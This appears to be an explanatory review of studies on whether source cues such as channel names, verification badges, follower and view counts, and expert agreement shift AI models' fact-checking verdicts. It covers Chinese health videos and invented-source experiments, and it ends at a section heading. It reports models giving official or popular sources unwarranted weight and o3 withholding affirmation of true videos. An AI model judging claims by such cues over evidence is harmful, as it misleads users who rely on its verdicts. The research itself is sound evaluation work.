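# How source identity, verification status and popularity cues affect AI truth judgements

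## What a source cue is and when it counts as evidence

People now ask AI models whether claims are true, often claims they saw on social media. The model often receives other details with the claim, such as the account's name, a verification badge, a follower count or the number of likes. Researchers have begun to test whether these details change a model's verdict on the same claim. Whether they should change it depends on what the model already knows.

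*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), a study of AI fact-checkers, uses as an example the claim "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar," which the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated false. Suppose a model judges a post making this claim twice, first from an unknown account, @uhxor2kea, and then from an invented account called Connecticut Gaming Statistics, which has a badge and 400,000 followers. (Strictly, a researcher would change the name, badge and follower count one at a time, because the two prompts in a minimal pair should differ by only one cue.) If the model can recall the state's actual take, it should give the same answer both times. Otherwise, it can reasonably give the second post a little extra credit, because a state agency would probably have the figure and a random account might not. How much depends on how often official-looking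 accounts get such things right and how easily anyone can make an account look official.

A cue is information about a claim's source or reception that is not part of the claim or its supporting evidence. A distractor is a cue that should not change the verdict in a given case, because it adds no information about the claim's truth beyond what the judge already has. A verification badge can therefore be useful to one judge but a distractor for another who has already looked up the claim's figures.

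Verification status is a platform's confirmation of who runs an account, usually shown as a badge. *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the badge classes on the video platform Douyin: yellow for public figures, experts and influential creators, blue for companies, and red for government agencies, state-affiliated media and non-profits. A red badge on a government agency's account establishes that the agency runs it, but the agency can still post something false.

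Authority bias means giving a source's standing more weight than it warrants when judging a claim. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news writing, contrasts two sentences about a fictional nutrition expert. In the first, she warns that a new formula could be devastating for children. In the second, she reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes from a study she led, with its sample size and p-value. Only the first counts as a trigger, because it relies on her reputation instead of evidence.

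The bandwagon effect, or herd effect, means giving a claim more credit because many people appear to accept or share it.

Both ideas come from research on people. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) recounts how Carl Hovland and colleagues showed in 1953 that identical messages shift beliefs by different amounts depending on how expert the audience thinks the speaker is. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) describes an earlier Hovland study, which found that Americans believed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines. This source effect is arguably sensible, and it becomes a bias only when people trust a source more than its reliability justifies.

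In 1950 the economist Harvey Leibenstein applied the bandwagon effect to shopping, describing how some people want a product more because others are buying it. Around the same time, Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines, and many went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. Psychologists distinguish between treating other people's answers as information and going along with them to fit in. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) point out in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* that a language model has no embarrassment to avoid, so any conformity it shows must come from habits learned in training or from something like an estimate of who is reliable.

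### How a cue reaches a model, and how researchers read its judgement

A source cue usually reaches a model as text in its prompt. In AlDahoul and Zaki's experiment, the prompt starts with a request for help with fact-checking and four solved examples. Next come a couple of lines describing the account (handle, city, job, university, age, star sign, followers and fact-check history), the post, and the question of whether it is true or false. Bajaj and Tiganj add only one sentence, for instance that nine domain experts answered the same question and all said no.

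A model's judgement takes one of three forms, and the simplest to collect is a stated rating. Huang and colleagues ask for a number from 1 to 7. AlDahoul and Zaki, for most of the commercial models they test, ask for a number from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). Ratings can register small shifts, but models use the scale unevenly. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites earlier work in which models mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100%, usually in multiples of five. If a model already gives a claim 100%, a favourable cue can't raise the rating, so the researcher can't tell whether the cue had any influence.

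A one-word verdict, "True" or "False", is closer to what a user would see, but it is much coarser because it changes only when a cue shifts the model's judgement past the threshold between the two.

The third option is to look at the probabilities behind the verdict. Before producing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. AlDahoul and Zaki take the probabilities of the two answer words, adding up several spellings of each, and compute

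p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False)).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "False" and 0.32 to "True", with the rest spread over other words. Then p is 0.60. If an official-looking account name lowers p to 0.52, the verdict is still "False", and only the probabilities show the shift.

In AlDahoul and Zaki's study, some posters had two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false. This was a positive control, a cue that should change the verdict and so shows whether the test can detect an effect. All seven commercial models showed more doubt about those posters in their ratings or, for GPT-4o, in its answer probabilities. But the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. Someone who saw only the verdicts might have concluded that a poster's record doesn't affect these three models.

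Many companies don't release probabilities; GPT-4o was the only one of the seven models for which the researchers could get them. And when a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of the final word mostly reflects the conclusion that particular chain of reasoning reached. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) therefore ask small reasoning models the same question up to 500 times and count the answers.

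Some experiments also compare a model with earlier versions of itself to find out when in training it began reacting to cues. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the kind marked as better. These comparisons are possible only if the developer publishes the intermediate versions, which rules out most commercial models.

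### The likelihood ratio

To decide whether a cue deserves any weight, compare how often it accompanies true claims with how often it accompanies false ones. The likelihood ratio is

P(cue given true) / P(cue given false).

A cue is evidence for the claim if its likelihood ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and not evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the cue (the posterior) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior) multiplied by this ratio. *BASIL* (2025) applies this to language models by asking a model for its prior and both likelihoods, then calculating what its posterior should be.

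In an invented example, half of 1,000 posts are true, and a badge appears on 30% of the true posts and 20% of the false ones. That makes 150 true posts with a badge and 100 false ones, so a post with a badge has a 60% chance of being true. Badges are 1.5 times as common on true posts, so seeing one raises the odds that a post is true from 1:1 to 1.5:1. A missing badge is weak evidence that a post is false, since 350 of the 750 posts without one are true, or about 47%.

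A judge that jumps from 50% to 90% on seeing the badge treats it as if the ratio were 9. It is right to raise its estimate but raises it much too far, expecting 10 in every 100 badged posts to be false when 40 are. A judge that stays at 50% makes the opposite mistake and misses a small gain in accuracy. With no other evidence, calling the badged posts true and the rest false gets 550 of the 1,000 right, against about 500 for guessing.

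Whether a real cue is evidence of accuracy has to be measured. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health videos on social media, found no strong correlation between a video's accuracy and its likes, views or followers, so the likelihood ratio for popularity is probably close to 1 for that kind of content. It may be different for other kinds. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that public reactions can be a reliable signal of whether a post is true. This is compatible with the *RELIANCE* result if "reactions" includes comments, because comments explaining why a post is wrong carry information that a count of likes doesn't. Models may not weigh these cues well. Jhang reports a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied on a source's popularity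 about twice as much as on its reliability.

Experimenters can also fix the ratio themselves. Bajaj and Tiganj assigned the experts' answers at random, so the experts were right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, which makes the ratio 1. They did not tell the model this. Outside the laboratory, nine experts who agree are usually worth listening to, so a model that follows them may be applying a rule that works well there. Bajaj and Tiganj accept this and say they measure sensitivity to how the source is framed, not how well a model learns who is reliable.

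Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt. Their questions have four options, and a predictor names one of them. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r and picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs. It then names a given option with probability r if that option is correct and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is 3r/(1 − r). At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the prediction should not change the model's confidence in any option. Below 25%, the prediction should make the model less confident in the named option.

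In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B both moved towards the option a predictor named, even when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at 25% or zero. They also responded far too weakly to differences in accuracy. Raising it from 5% to 95% should change the logarithm of the odds by 5.89, but the change was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. These are very small models, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

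### When somebody has already checked

If the judge in the slot machine example finds Connecticut's published figures, it might then put the chance that the claim is true at 0.1%. A badge with a ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 0.15%. Even this increase is too large if the badge mattered only because an agency tends to know the figures, since the judge now has them. After a conclusive check, the cue should add almost nothing.

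In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use a source's track record as evidence. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios, and in one part of the test two sources contradict each other. One source has been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. Taken at face value, these track records favour the better source's version by 7 to 1, so swapping them should reverse the model's choice. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice completely. Qwen3.8-27B didn't change its choice, although it could identify the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the matter, eleven of the thirteen models, including these two, answered correctly more than 96% of the time. The exceptions were two small Qwen models.

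In those scenarios, the prompt included the check. The results are less consistent when the model has to supply it from memory. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that four models shifted further towards clearly false claims as the source became more prestigious, by one to two points on the study's stance measure when the source was the World Health Organization. On sweeping, absolute claims, a more prestigious source made the same models more resistant.

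### The case for trusting sources

It can be reasonable to rely on sources, and often there is no practical alternative. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that an earthquake struck the middle of the Pacific yesterday. Logic and common sense can't refute it, and a model without a search tool has no training data about yesterday, but a seismological agency has instruments that can detect earthquakes. Similarly, most people can't check a drug trial by rerunning it. Research on people also treats expert opinion as evidence. Jhang cites Harris and colleagues (2016), who modelled it with Bayesian networks in which the weight of an expert's opinion depends on the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness.

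Automated fact-checking has relied on sources for years. *AuthorityBench* (2026) notes that a speaker's history of true and false statements is a main signal for judging new ones in LIAR, a widely used collection of political claims, and that other systems use the authority and popularity of websites.

Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but they note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people on the margins of a society are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account is. They conclude that there is no perfect, context-independent ranking of sources that models should learn. The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion, since an agency's record on slot machine revenue is weak evidence of its record on a subject such as nutrition.

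There is also an objection about fairness, which the arithmetic can't settle. AlDahoul and Zaki use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "testimonial injustice" to describe a system doubting a claim because of who makes it. Even if a person's job correlates slightly with accuracy, it might still be a poor reason to disbelieve them.

How much to trust a cue also depends on how hard it is to fake. Anyone can choose an official-sounding account name. If AI fact-checkers trust such names, people who post falsehoods have a reason to adopt them. The cue then appears on more false posts, and its likelihood ratio falls. A record of accurate posts is harder to fake because someone must have checked the posts.

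## Channel names and view counts in Chinese health videos

Huang and colleagues tested whether channel names and counts of views, likes, shares and comments change AI models' judgements of 200 health videos from Chinese social media. They released the study in January 2026 and published it in the Findings of ACL that July. They conclude that models show both authority bias and a herd effect. Channel names did change the ratings, but it is less clear that this was a mistake, and the popularity results are evidence against a herd effect.

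### The videos and the models

The 200 videos come from Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and its rival Kuaishou. Their median length is 44.5 seconds, and half of them make a false claim. The subjects go somewhat beyond health, with 78 videos about medicine and lifestyle, 44 about processed food and additives, 41 about fresh produce and livestock, and 37 about cookware, appliances and household chemicals. One of the false videos claims that the coating on non-stick pans contains toxic substances that build up in the body. This was once true, but manufacturers have since changed the coatings. Another warns against reusing PET plastic bottles because they supposedly release plasticisers when heated.

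The researchers collected the false and true videos differently, which matters for the results. For the false ones, they started from 100 cases that professional fact-checking channels had debunked and looked for the original videos. For the true ones, they took verified claims from Piyao, an official Chinese website for refuting rumours, and searched for promotional or educational videos that agreed with them. Xinhua's *China launches official online rumor information platform* (2018) reports that a centre under the country's internet regulator hosts Piyao and that Xinhua's own website operates it.

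For every false video, the researchers wrote out the core claim, explained why it was wrong and gathered evidence against it, such as academic papers, national standards and legal documents. They also classified the accounts that posted the 200 videos by their Douyin badges. Unverified accounts posted 91 of the videos, verified individuals 43, enterprises 42, and organisations such as government agencies 24.

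Eight models judged the videos: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Thinking, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. All date from 2024 or 2025, well before the models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested on political claims.

The models received the videos in five forms: the core claim alone, as the researchers had written it; the on-screen text; a transcript of the speech; a series of still frames; and the frames and transcript together. The researchers told each model that it was an expert fact-checker and asked it for an explanation followed by a rating. A rating of 1 meant the model was very confident that the content had no misinformation, 7 meant it was very confident that the content did, and 4 meant it had no confidence either way.

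### The belief score

Huang and colleagues convert each rating, r, into a belief score, which measures how confidently the rating agrees with the truth. Written on a scale of 0 to 100, the formula is

for a false video: 100 × max((r − 4)/3, 0)

for a true video: 100 × max((4 − r)/3, 0).

A false video gets 100 points if a model rates it 7, 67 for a 6, 33 for a 5 and none for a 4 or lower. The scale is reversed for true videos.

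The score rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Given both frames and transcript, o3 averaged 54.0 on false videos but only 16.3 on true ones. The researchers found from its reasoning that it avoids affirming that a video is correct, so it earned few points even when it had no real objection. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score in this setting, at 71.5, and o3 had the lowest, at 35.2.

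A model that tends to accept videos as true can also score fairly well without being good at telling true videos from false ones. When Qwen2.5-VL was given only the frames, it scored 89.0 on true videos and 0.0 on false ones, so it didn't rate a single false video above 4. Its overall score was still 44.5, higher than o3's 40.7 in the same setting. A model that answered 1 for every video would score 50.

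Because the belief score cannot fall below zero, it also hides some of the shifts that a study of cues is meant to detect. Suppose a model rates a false claim 4, meaning undecided, but rates it 1, meaning complete trust, when the claim is attributed to a government agency. The belief score is zero both times. It also stays at zero when a model's rating of a true video moves from 7 to 5. A change in the average belief score may therefore understate how far the ratings moved.

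### Ratings with and without the channel name

For the main channel experiment, the models judged the written claims, once alone and once with the name of the channel that had posted the video. Since only the name differs, each pair of prompts is a minimal pair. These are the average belief scores over the eight models:

| Account class | False, no name | False, with name | True, no name | True, with name |
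|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 72.0 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Individual | 53.0 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| Enterprise | 61.5 | 61.8 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
| Organisation | 47.1 | 36.8 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| All videos | 66.2 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 70.0 |

When no names were shown, the models scored 24.9 points lower on organisations' false videos than on those from unverified accounts. Authority bias can't explain that gap, so something in the claims themselves must have made the organisations' false videos harder to catch. With names shown, the scores were 36.8 for organisations and 73.0 for unverified accounts. Huang and colleagues cite this 36.2-point gap as evidence of authority bias, but the gap without names was more than two-thirds as large.

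The researchers note that the gap appears either way and take this to suggest that verified accounts produce more deceptive content. The videos' topics could also contribute to the gap. With frames and transcripts, the models averaged 66.5 on medicine and lifestyle but 41.5 on fresh produce and livestock, and different kinds of account may post about different topics. The topic scores for written claims would be the right way to check this, but they conflict with the main results. GPT-4o scores 63.3 on false claims overall but no higher than 60.3 on any of the four topics, and an average can't be higher than all the scores that go into it.

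The difference between the columns is the effect of showing the channel name. On false videos, showing the name lowered the score by 10.3 points for organisations and changed it by a point or less for the other three classes. On true videos, it raised the score in every class, by 3.0 points for individuals, 5.4 for both unverified accounts and enterprises, and 10.1 for organisations.

Overall, the names improved the models' judgements. The average belief score rose from 65.3 to 68.1, with increases for all eight models. Nearly all of the improvement came from true videos.

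Random variation is unlikely to explain that improvement. In five runs on the claims without names, GPT-4o scored between 71.7 and 73.7 on the true ones, compared with 78.3 when names were included. On the false claims, it scored 61.7 with names, which is within the range of 61.0 to 63.3 from the five runs without them.

The researchers also plot the change in the raw ratings, which have no floor. They report a clear trend: the higher the class, from unverified accounts up to organisations, the more the name lowered the rating. A lower rating means that the model became more trusting, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on how the belief score works.

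The prompt, however, gave the models a channel name without a badge or the account's class. A model would have had to infer from the name alone that an account belonged to a government agency or a state broadcaster. This is often easy for a hospital or a ministry and much harder for a verified individual, whose channel name can look like anyone else's. That might be why names from verified individuals had so little effect. The paper's conclusion attributes the bias to verification status, which goes further than the experiment, because no model was directly told an account's verification status.

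### Shuffling the names

Comparing the same claim with and without its channel name leaves each name attached to its own video. A name like "Kitchen Safety Lab" (an invented example) might then help a model work out what a vague claim is about, as well as making the claim sound authoritative. So Huang and colleagues also shuffled the names, pairing each video with five drawn at random, either from the channels behind the false videos or from those behind the true ones. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL then rated the results.

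Both models gave more trusting ratings when the channel name came from the true set, whether the video was true or false and whether the model saw only the claim or the frames and transcript. Because names were paired with videos at random, differences between the videos can't explain this result. It is the study's best evidence that channel names themselves influence verdicts.

The researchers then asked the two models directly whether each channel was reliable, yes or no. GPT-4o called 28.8% of the names in the true set reliable, compared with 2.25% in the false set. Qwen2.5-VL did so for 19.2% and 1.12%. The two lower percentages match 2 and 1 out of 89 names, so they rest on very few positive answers. Both models called most names in both sets unreliable, but the large majority of the names they called reliable belonged to channels that had posted something true.

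This result fits the researchers' view that an unstated judgement of the channel affects the verdict on the claim. It also suggests that this judgement was fairly accurate, at least on these 200 videos, so relying on it may have been reasonable.

The shuffling test also doesn't isolate authority, because it sorts names by whether their videos were true rather than by account class. Names from the true set probably include more hospitals and agencies, but a name can seem trustworthy for other reasons, such as containing a word for science. Swapping the names of organisations and unverified accounts on the same claims would have tested authority more directly.

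### Six false videos

The largest harmful effect in the study is the drop from 47.1 to 36.8 on false videos from organisations. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such videos there were, which the paper doesn't report. It gives only the total for each class, which is 24 for organisations.

The published averages make it possible to work this out, because the score for all false videos has to equal the average of the four class scores, weighted by the number of videos in each. A split of 64 unverified, 14 individual, 16 enterprise and 6 organisation videos fits. Without names, for instance, it gives

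(64 × 72.0 + 14 × 53.0 + 16 × 61.5 + 6 × 47.1) / 100 = 66.2,

which is the published figure. The matching split for true videos is 27, 29, 26 and 18. Together the two splits add up to the class totals, and they reproduce the overall scores of all eight models on false and true videos, with and without names, to within 0.15 points.

The published scores are further evidence that the number is six. Each false video can contribute zero, one, two or three rating steps above the midpoint, so six videos allow at most 18 steps, and a model's score must be a multiple of 100/18, or about 5.6. Every published score for organisations' false videos is such a multiple, apart from rounding. These counts are reconstructed from the averages, not tallied from the released dataset, Fine-VDK, but they would be unlikely to fit this well if they were wrong.

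On that basis, this is what happened to each model's scores on the organisations' videos when the names appeared:

| Model | False, no name | False, with name | Change in rating steps | True, no name | True, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 50.0 | −2 | 76.0 | 83.3 |
| o3 | 44.3 | 22.3 | −4 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.0 | 55.7 | −1 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.0 | 55.7 | −1 | 59.3 | 76.0 |
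| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.7 | 27.7 | 0 | 61.0 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.7 | 27.7 | 0 | 52.0 | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 22.3 | −2 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Thinking | 61.0 | 33.3 | −5 | 57.3 | 77.7 |

Eight models each judged six videos, and the total drop across those 48 judgements was 15 rating steps. Nine of those steps come from o3 and Seed. The two Qwen models show no change, possibly because of a floor effect. Their scores started so low that they had probably already rated several of the six videos at 4 or below, so any further trust wouldn't register.

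No model's score on these videos went up, which is some evidence of a real effect. But all eight models judged the same six videos, so their results aren't eight independent tests of how AI models treat official sources. As few as two videos could have produced the entire drop, since a single video can lower a model's score by up to three steps and no model's score fell by more than five. If the channels behind those two videos had unusually impressive names, or made unusually hard-to-check claims, another six videos might have given a different result.

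Huang and colleagues defend their small dataset by saying they put annotation quality ahead of quantity. That is a fair choice for measuring how well models detect misinformation, where each score on false videos averages a hundred carefully annotated cases, but it doesn't help much with a comparison that depends on six of those cases.

The rise in trust for true videos is based on more evidence. Eighteen of the true videos came from organisations, and seven of the eight models trusted them more when shown the channel names, while o3 showed no change. The evidence that official-sounding names make models more trusting is therefore fairly solid, and much stronger than the evidence that they lead models to believe false videos.

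### Whether the models were wrong to trust the names

Establishing authority bias requires knowing how strong the name was as evidence, as well as the size of the shift. In the reconstructed counts, organisations posted 18 of the 100 true videos and 6 of the 100 false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A judge who knew only that an organisation had posted a video should therefore have raised the chance that its claim was true from 50% to 75%. Unverified accounts posted 27 of the true videos and 64 of the false ones, a ratio of about 0.42, which should have lowered the chance to about 30%.

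Part of this ratio probably comes from how the researchers found the videos. They took their true claims from an official rumour-refuting site, and government agencies and state media seem especially likely to post videos repeating what such a site publishes. This choice of source also probably affected how the claims are worded. Of the 100 true claims, 62 are phrased as denials, compared with 16 of the 100 false ones. Denials are thus almost four times as common among true claims, a higher ratio than for organisation accounts, presumably because a site that refutes rumours publishes a lot of denials. This doesn't show that denials on Douyin are generally that reliable, and the figure for organisations needs similar caution.

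Other evidence on whether an account's status indicates the quality of Chinese health videos is indirect. *Evaluating the quality and reliability of radiation dermatitis related videos*, a study of Douyin and the video site Bilibili, found that videos from healthcare professionals scored significantly higher on standard quality and reliability scales than those from other uploaders, but it did not test whether verified accounts did better. A badge may also certify something that has little to do with medical accuracy. For example, Li (2025), in *Over 13k public accounts verified as online news providers*, describes a red "V" that the internet regulator introduced for accounts it had licensed as news services.

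In August 2025, Chinese authorities issued a notice on verifying the medical backgrounds of people who make health content, as Wang (2025) reports in *China steps up supervision over online health science popularization*. If platforms enforce it well, a verified health account will be better evidence than it was before.

The organisations' names raised the score on true videos by 10.1 points and lowered it on false ones by 10.3. These changes show fairly clearly that the models became more trusting by about the same amount whether the claim was true or false, and got no better at telling the organisations' true claims from their false ones. A general increase in trust like this helps if most of what organisations post is true, and does harm if it isn't.

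In this dataset it raised the average score on the 24 organisation videos from 57.8 to 62.8, weighted by the reconstructed counts. The paper's combined column shows no gain (54.3 before, 54.2 after) because it gives the 6 false videos as much total weight as the 18 true ones. Equal weighting would be right for a platform where half of what organisations post is false.

Deferring to channel names can be right on average and still wrong for a particular claim. Seed scored 61.0 on the six false claims before the names were added, so it had some basis for rating at least some of them as doubtful. Its score fell to 33.3 with the names, although the evidence against the claims hadn't changed. Some deference was sensible if the original ratings were only guesses, but not if they were based on, say, a national standard that contradicted a claim. We can't tell from the ratings which was the case.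 We also can't calculate whether a model changed its ratings by more than a ratio of 3 would justify, because a rating of 5 or 6 doesn't correspond to a definite probability.

### Views, likes, shares and comments

For the popularity experiment, Huang and colleagues combined the statistics of the ten most-liked false videos in the dataset into one set of figures: 10 million views, 550,000 likes, 373,000 shares and 50,000 comments. They then scaled these figures by powers of ten to make nine levels, from 100 views, 5 likes, 3 shares and no comments up to 10 billion views and 550 million likes. GPT-4o, o3 and the two Qwen models rated the false videos at each level, both from the written claim and from video frames with a transcript.

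The models' belief scores rose as the view counts grew, meaning that they trusted the false videos less. Following the crowd would have lowered the scores. The researchers call the result surprising and suggest that high view counts made the models more confident in their initial judgements. In the introduction, they similarly describe it as better performance on more popular videos. Yet the paper's conclusion lists "significant Herd Effects" among its results, although the experiment found the opposite of a herd effect as the paper defines it.

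It's harder to say what the experiment did find, because the researchers ran it only on false videos. If higher view counts make a model more suspicious, its score on these videos will rise, but the score will also rise if higher counts simply make the model more confident. The floor at zero makes the two effects even harder to separate. Suppose a model rates two false videos 5 and 3, so it is right about the first and wrong about the second, and its average belief score is 16.7. If it becomes more confident in both judgements, the ratings go to 7 and 1. The second judgement is now worse, but its score can't fall below zero, so the average rises to 50. If the model instead becomes more suspicious, the ratings might go to 7 and 5, for an average of 66.7.

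Testing the models on true videos would have distinguished these explanations. A suspicious model would score lower on popular true videos, while a more confident one would generally score higher. The existing data might also help, through the raw ratings of false videos that the models wrongly trusted. Those ratings should move closer to 1 if popularity made the models more confident, and rise if it made them suspicious.

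If popularity makes a model less likely to judge a claim true, the model will be more likely to misjudge accurate health advice that goes viral as false. If popularity instead makes the model more confident in its judgements, it will state its mistakes more confidently, and users who take confidence as a sign of reliability will be worse off.

It is also unclear how much popularity should count when judging these videos. Popularity had little connection with accuracy in the *RELIANCE* study. In the study of radiation dermatitis videos, though, healthcare professionals received more likes, more comments and higher quality scores than other uploaders, so a well-liked video on that subject may be slightly more likely to be good.

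The experiment's highest popularity levels are also far above anything a model would encounter in use. The most-liked video in the dataset had 1.4 million likes, and the top level had almost 400 times as many. Ten billion views is more than one for every person on Earth. If a model trusts a clip about food additives less when given such a number, the reason may be that the number is implausible, and the model might treat an ordinary popular video quite differently.

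## Invented sources: account type, follower counts and repetition

Huang and colleagues used real channels and real claims, so a model's rating could depend on what it had learned about either in training. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem in a study released in January 2026 by inventing both the sources and the claims. Two sources contradict each other about a person, building or company that doesn't exist, and the model has to choose between them. The model can't have learned the answer or anything about either source in training, so if it consistently picks one kind of source, the label must be the reason.

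### Contradictions about people who don't exist

The fictional subjects come from NeoQA, an existing dataset of invented people, places, organisations, events and objects. The researchers used 373 of them to make 7,440 pairs of descriptions, with the two descriptions in each pair differing in a single detail. One pair describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner of "Evendese" nationality, whose date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other.

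The altered value has to be as believable as the original, or a model could choose on plausibility alone. The researchers kept numbers such as budgets within 20% of the original and exact dates within a year. For details such as professions, a language model generated alternatives, and one of the researchers checked them all by hand. Given the pairs without sources, the 13 models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version had much of an advantage.

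There are four types of source. Government agencies have names like Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, and newspapers combine a common American title, such as Herald, with a fictional place. Social media users have random handles like @GrantedMortal7505. Individual people have common American names, excluding any that belong to someone with an English Wikipedia page. An invented newspaper has no political leaning or history of errors for a model to recall, so its name conveys little except that it is a newspaper. When the researchers asked the models to sort the names into the four types, every model got at least 98% right.

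The researchers matched government agencies to the kind of subject, but used general newspapers and random usernames. A question about a person, for example, was paired with a civil registry, where someone would look up a date of birth. Some of the government sources' advantage may therefore come from their relevance to the question, which is a better reason to trust them than official standing alone.

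### The source preference formula

The prompt shows both tables, asks for the disputed value and offers the two values as options A and B. The researchers read off the probabilities of the two answer letters and rescale them to add up to 1, much as AlDahoul and Zaki do with "True" and "False". They do this once without sources and once with them. The source preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources).

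A positive number means that the source attached to A helped A more than the rival source helped B.

The Sarah Kim example can illustrate the calculation with invented probabilities. The 1986 date is listed first, as option A, and the 1987 date is option B. Without sources, the model gives 0.56 to "A" and 0.24 to "B", so P(A) is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. The researchers then credit the 1986 date to the civil registry and the 1987 date to a social media user. The model now gives 0.64 to "A" and 0.16 to "B", so P(A) is 0.80. The source preference is the difference between the two values of P(A), which is 10 percentage points in favour of the registry.

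The model had no good reason to favour 1986 to begin with, so the 0.70 probably reflects the table's position. Many of the 13 models lean towards the first or the second table, some heavily, so the researchers show every pair in both orders. With the registry's table second, this model might give the registry's date 0.30 without sources and 0.44 with them, a preference of 14 points. The preference averages 12 points over the two orders, although the model chose the first table all four times.

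Position bias also makes a model look less sensitive to sources than it is. A cue that moves an undecided model from 50% to 73% would, with the same weight, move a model at 98% only to 99.3% and a model at 2% only to 5.3%. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (rank correlation −0.4), so Schuster and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative.

### Which sources the models preferred

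Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as preferring government to newspapers, newspapers to people and people to government. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer letters to numbers, reworded the instruction or stopped mentioning sources in it, although only 9 models put both institutions on top with the reworded instruction.

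All 13 models preferred a table from any of the four source types, even a random username, to a table marked "No source available". Some of that preference may be a reaction to the label, which can read like a warning. When the researchers removed the label and gave no source, the preference for institutions shrank, and naming an individual no longer had a consistent effect.

None of this establishes authority bias, because the facts are invented and nobody can say how often a Silverbine Heights registry gets dates of birth right. Most people would also choose the registry's answer on a question like Sarah Kim's date of birth.

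To test popularity, the researchers paired newspapers with different circulations and users with different follower counts. One newspaper in each pair had a circulation between 100 and 5,000, and the other between 25,000 and 600,000. One user had fewer than 100 followers, and the other between 1,000 and 999,999. All 13 models tended to favour the more popular source. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the size of the number alone doesn't explain it. They describe this check only for circulation, so the follower result is a little less secure. The follower result also concerns accounts with no other signs of credibility, unlike the real outlets whose follower counts are covered in a later section.

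In the Chinese video study, by contrast, higher view counts made models trust false videos less. Both findings can be right, because a follower count describes an account, while a view count describes a single post. Also, when two answers are equally plausible, even a weak reason can decide which one a model picks.

Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people and women, as well as newspapers from the subject's own area. The preference for women is unexpected, because in the studies Schuster and colleagues cite, human audiences found men more credible. Models varied in whether they favoured handles that look like real names over random ones.

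All the prompts were in English, and the researchers based the names of the newspapers and people on American ones. They expect that other languages could produce a different ranking.

### Allowing models to abstain and asking them directly

These tests made models choose A or B, although the sensible answer when two unsourced tables contradict each other is that nobody can tell which is right. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this option less than 4% of the probability on average, with or without sources. Only Llama 3.1 70B and the three largest Qwen2.5 models gave it much more, between about 30% and 59%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave it 0.2%.

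Adding sources had no consistent effect on abstention. It raised the average abstention rate from 46% to 56% in one Qwen model and lowered it from 59% to 46% in another. Eleven of the 13 models ranked the four source types in the same order when they could abstain, so the forced choice didn't create the ranking.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared these stated preferences with the models' earlier behaviour for 15 pairs of source types or traits in 13 models, a total of 195 comparisons. The stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour and was significantly stronger in 139 comparisons, and it was reversed in 38, or about a fifth. For instance, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured young people over old ones when answering questions, but rated old people as more credible when asked directly.

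Many of the reversals brought an unusual model into line with the others. Agreement between models was 0.59 for behaviour and 0.77 for stated preferences, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Surveying models' stated preferences about sources would therefore make those preferences look stronger and more uniform than they are in use.

### Two users against one government agency

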